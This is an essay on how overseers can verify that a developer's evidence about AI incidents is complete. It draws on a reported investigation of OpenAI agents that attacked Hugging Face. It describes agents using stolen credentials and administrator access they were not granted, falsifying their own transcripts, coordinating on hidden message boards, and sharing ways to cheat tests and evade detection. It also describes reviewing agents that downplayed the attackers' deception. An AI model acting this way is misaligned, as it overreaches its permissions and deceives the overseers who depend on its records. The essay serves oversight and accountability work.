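No AI developer appears to have publicly claimed privilege over an investigation of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly gave other reasons for withholding material, such as intellectual property and the protection of victims. Katherine Robertson, who was leading Alabama's investigation, said on 16 September that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". *Katherine Robertson* (Knowles, 2026) reports her complaint but mentions no claim of privilege. OpenAI may have claimed privilege in the list of withheld documents that the subpoena required, but that list is not public.

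Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the company redact legally privileged material. A company has good reason not to share legal advice with an embedded evaluator at all, since doing so could waive the privilege. OpenAI has successfully defended its privilege in copyright litigation. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* describes a February 2026 ruling that OpenAI could deny wrongdoing without disclosing its lawyers' advice to the other side.

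A privilege claim would be harder to win for an incident investigation that the company would have carried out anyway. After hackers stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, partly because Mandiant already had a contract to do such work and the bank had shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. After a 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran two separate investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers, and a court let it withhold most of the records from the second.

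AI developers will probably copy Target and run separate technical and legal investigations. An overseer should therefore request the technical investigation and all its logs, but not the lawyers' report unless the company relies on it. If the company has sent every engineer's findings through its lawyers, the overseer can still interview the engineers about what happened.

Privilege may not cover legal work done with a chatbot. NAAG's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes a fraud defendant who used the free version of Claude to outline his legal arguments and then sent the results to his lawyer. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February that the documents were not privileged, in part because Claude is not a lawyer. A developer's employee who asks a chatbot whether the company is liable for an incident may therefore create a record that an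 attorney general can demand. The result could differ if a lawyer directed the work and the system kept it confidential.

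## Whether an outsider can tell that the evidence is complete

Even if a company claims no privilege and hands over everything an overseer asks for, it can still leave something out, because it decides where to look for evidence. An overseer who receives 300 transcripts cannot tell from reading them whether another thousand exist. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt had this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, and found a way to measure how much evidence they were missing.

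### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question.

The agreement left out several questions from METR's own recently published list for such investigations. The investigators were not to ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

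OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package store that the agents misused, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are sensible for a study of that one attack, but the investigators had no mandate to check whether the first such access really was on 26 June. Nearly all the transcripts they received dated from 7 July or later, so they saw little from the first eleven days.

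Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices on three visits of about two days each. OpenAI had originally planned only the first. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

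OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The report marks most of the redactions, but readers cannot tell how the emphasis changed.

### How the evidence grew

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which arrived late on the last day of the visit. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble.

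During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete their set of transcripts was. Whenever an agent posted on the message board, its transcript should have recorded the action. The investigators drew 100 posts at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. If they had all the transcripts, they should have found nearly all of those agents.

Fifteen of the 100 posts were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them to an author. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. The company then repeated the test with 2,000 posts, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those. After allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

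OpenAI deserves credit for running the larger test, reporting an awkward result and inviting the investigators back. But by then the investigators had already submitted several drafts and offered to publish without the broader data. A less thorough team might have described the attack using less than a third of the evidence.

On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators had already seen. The company had assembled the earlier set by looking for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, so that selection depended on someone's idea of what the intrusion looked like. It assembled the new set by searching for every ExploitGym transcript between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. Someone who knows nothing about the attack can understand that rule and repeat the search.

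The investigators then drew another 100 posts and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, they found only an agent that had probably written the post or a script that had probably sent it. They could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it, because some broke off early and others lost material when the agents' computing environments reset.

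The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase of some project, was the name of an agent that had given out hundreds of assignments. Before that visit, they had been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was.

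### What the sampling check could miss

The check compared the transcripts with a single message board, so it could not reveal an agent that took part in the attack without posting there. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the messages they exchanged through Artifactory. The investigators found that figure plausible but did not check it carefully. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages, but they couldn't rule it out.

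The transcripts that agents falsified are a different problem, because a complete set of records can still be wrong. The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. This figure is better read as a minimum, because all the cases they found were obvious, small-scale tests. Careful forgeries would be harder to spot, and the automated search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted these transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had, but this doesn't establish that the transcripts were accurate.

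AI agents did most of the investigators' reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free credits. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in Time, describes this dependence. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

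The reading agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The reading agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first reading agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. An overseer could reduce this risk by giving part of the reading to another developer's model, if the host company allowed it.

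*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and found that the model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. An overseer who investigates such a model in future might be unable to tell what it was trying to do, even with every transcript.

### What others found

Wijk and colleagues published their report on 26 August. Nine days later, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that Senator Blumenthal would soon ask about. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, credits the discovery to a group that included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. The pair had been searching the internet for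 signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tests and avoid detection. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. Four people said attempts to widen the company's internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said the claim about its lawyers was false. It also said the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it.

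OpenAI's second point is fair, but it also shows that whether evidence is complete depends on the question. The investigators had nearly all the transcripts from the agents that used one message board in one week. Those covered most of the attack on Hugging Face, but only a small part of what the investigators would need to work out how often OpenAI's agents escaped. A legislator who heard only that the data covered over 90% of the activity could easily have thought it was nearly complete for both questions.

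The investigators' report did contain a clue in a footnote, which mentioned that several OpenAI researchers had described the models as having a general tendency, since at least May, to set up unauthorised message boards. The agreed questions did not cover earlier incidents, but the investigators learned of them by interviewing staff. Overseers therefore have good reason to insist on speaking to employees, even when the company offers plenty of data.

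Volunteers kept looking after the story broke. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was adding to the list within hours. Fortune (2026) reported several more sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages or shared data. But volunteers can find only what agents leave in public, and they cannot be sure whose agents left it.

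Some evidence may no longer exist. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, draws on the company's disclosures to report that agents had used a message board since May and that their activity crashed the service that held it. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and wiped the board as a side effect. There is no reason to think anyone meant to destroy evidence, and some of the messages may survive in transcripts. OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' written reasoning had not run on the evaluations in this incident, so it had no alerts from them to hand over.

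### Two views of the investigation

Critics say that OpenAI shaped the outcome by setting the terms. Senator Blumenthal wrote that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that a truly independent investigation was impossible under these terms. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) described the limits of the investigation as more frightening than the details of the attack.

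Wildeford's comparison is partly right. The investigators had very little time, and the early message board was gone. But OpenAI had locked away the main model rather than destroying it, and eventually supplied nearly all the transcripts within the scope it had set.

David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, raised the problem that access can be revoked, which more data would not solve. He told Nolan that he wanted dozens of people with no relationship to the company to take as long as they needed.

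The investigators largely concede Krueger's point. They write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that this affected judgment calls they made "while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They still stand by their conclusions, describe OpenAI as very forthcoming and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

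I find this defence fairly convincing on the facts they reported, because the report includes damaging findings, such as the falsified transcripts, and explains the sampling check well enough for readers to judge it. The defence is less convincing about emphasis, because readers cannot know how the report would have read if its writers had never needed to return. The terms had at least improved since October 2025, when METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish a review of the company's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b.

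### What an accident board could demand

METR has described what a full investigation would need, which is far more than OpenAI provided. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, has many comparable powers by law. The middle column draws on The Decoder's account of METR's proposal.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | A full inquiry, according to METR | The NTSB after an air accident |
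|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | Nature and extent of the misbehaviour, its causes in training, and whether the planned fixes would work | The board decides |
| Records | Data that OpenAI supplied | Complete transcripts, or access to the systems needed to reconstruct events; searches of training data | Can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas |
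| Witnesses | Nine researchers who agreed to talk | Interviews with staff | Can require testimony under oath |
| The thing that failed | No access to the main model | Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Can examine and test the aircraft and its parts |
| Time | Six days | Weeks or months | Often a year or more |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Independent researchers lead the inquiry or review it in depth | The board publishes its own findings, with some protection for trade secrets |

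METR would also like investigators to be able to retrain a model without part of its training data, to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. This could reveal a cause that doesn't appear in any transcript, but it might be extremely expensive for a large model. Short of retraining, I think the most important thing OpenAI withheld was the ability to run the model. The investigators could read what agents had written about their motives, but they couldn't change one detail of the test and see whether the agents attacked again.

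Another advantage for the NTSB is that an airline must preserve the wreckage, recordings and relevant records until the board takes or releases them. This duty applies even if the board has not sent the airline a letter.

The board depends on the companies it investigates. It usually invites the airline and the manufacturer to take part, because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers from the technical work and writes the conclusions itself. The companies still have an interest in steering the investigation towards someone else's mistake. A board for AI would need developers' engineers just as much, and would have the same problem.

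Legal powers also cannot recover a record that nobody kept. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The NTSB wanted to know who had removed and refitted the panel at Boeing's factory. Two months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing still had not supplied records of that work or the names of the crew involved. Boeing soon provided the names but said it could find no record of the work, and its security video had been overwritten. The plane's voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had also recorded over the accident.

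Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts called in September 2026 for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The Boeing case suggests that such an agency would need rules on what developers must record, as well as powers to demand those records. Its investigators would not need OpenAI's invitation to return, which would remove the conflict that the METR and Redwood investigators described.

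### Checks from inside the company

Employees may know of records that outsiders have no reason to ask for. Unnamed insiders told Reuters what OpenAI had known about the wiki, and the company's researchers told METR and Redwood about the earlier message boards. But employees can be wrong or see only one team's work, so an overseer should treat a tip as a reason to request a record, not as a substitute for it.

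On 29 October Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman to protest the firing of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company had apparently checked the researchers' personal phones. It found they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

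The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned those warnings.

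OpenAI denies that it fired the three for raising safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Because the messages disappeared, both sides may find it hard to prove their accounts. The researchers also warned that the firings may have a "chilling" effect on other employees, according to Dent (2026) in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their incidents.

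The argument predates these incidents. In 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better whistleblower protection, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Whistleblowers also complained that year that OpenAI's nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements kept staff from speaking to regulators, as Whistleblowers Blog reported.

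California's SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report problems internally.

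This law would probably not have protected someone who took a concern to Redwood, because a private research group is not on the list of recipients. The law also leaves out an engineer who notices that a log is missing but has no safety role. California's general whistleblower law covers more kinds of employee, but mainly when they report a suspected violation of the law, and concealing an incident from the public may not be illegal.

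Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report dangers or violations to a federal regulator or to Congress, and would stop companies from using employment contracts to waive that right. It does not appear to have passed. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it may give little protection to an engineer working in San Francisco.

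A useful addition to any of these laws would be protection for employees who answer questions from an evaluator the company invited in. The evaluator could keep the information confidential, so the company would lose little. Without such protection, employees have good reason to say as little as possible when asked whether the evaluators have seen everything.

OpenAI also has the safety committee of its nonprofit's board, which was to oversee the company's investigation. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay to a model's release. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Such a committee would find it hard to check whether its briefing was complete.

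### Practical tests of completeness

An overseer can begin with a preservation order, but it can come too late. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, from Fox Business, covers the states' letter of 3 August, sent about a month after OpenAI had wiped the early message board. A standing rule would work better. It could, for example, require a developer to copy any affected system before rebuilding it, once its security staff have linked an alert to the developer's own models. The rule should cover the model and the test environment as well as the logs, since investigators may need to run the test again. OpenAI's decision to encrypt the model after the attack might satisfy this requirement if it keeps the key.

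Random sampling takes little effort by comparison. OpenAI completed its check of 2,000 posts within five days of receiving the investigators' second report. The overseer should draw the sample itself, from a record the developer did not select. Victims' records are especially good for this. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions during the attack. An overseer could pick some of these at random and ask OpenAI for the transcript of the agent behind each one. This would also catch agents that never used the message board.

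The sample size an overseer needs depends on how small a gap it must be able to detect, as with the FBI's wiretap memoranda. If 1% of actions are missing from the developer's data, a sample of 100 actions has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. If 0.1% are missing, the overseer would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same 95% chance.

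Independent copies of a developer's logs make later tampering easier to detect. The developer could send its logs, as they are created, to a system that its AI agents and most of its staff cannot alter. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record AI misbehaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems, because AI systems have begun to cover it up.

If the developer did not want an outsider to hold its logs, it could instead deposit a cryptographic hash of each day's logs. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it would almost certainly change if even one character of the file changed. An overseer who later received the logs could recompute the hashes and compare them with the deposited ones, without having held any secrets in the meantime. But matching hashes would show only that nobody had changed the logs after the deposit. They would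 not have exposed the agents that falsified their transcripts as they went along.

Sworn certification gives a named person a reason to make sure that the search was thorough. Alabama's subpoena requires it from OpenAI. The engineer who ran the search would be a better witness on this point than the chief executives. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reported that House Democrats wanted the chief executives to testify. In early August the engineer could have truthfully sworn that the investigators had every transcript the search had found, even though about 70% of the activity was missing. The certificate should therefore state which systems the company searched, what it searched for and which dates it covered, and report the result of a random check like the one the investigators ran.
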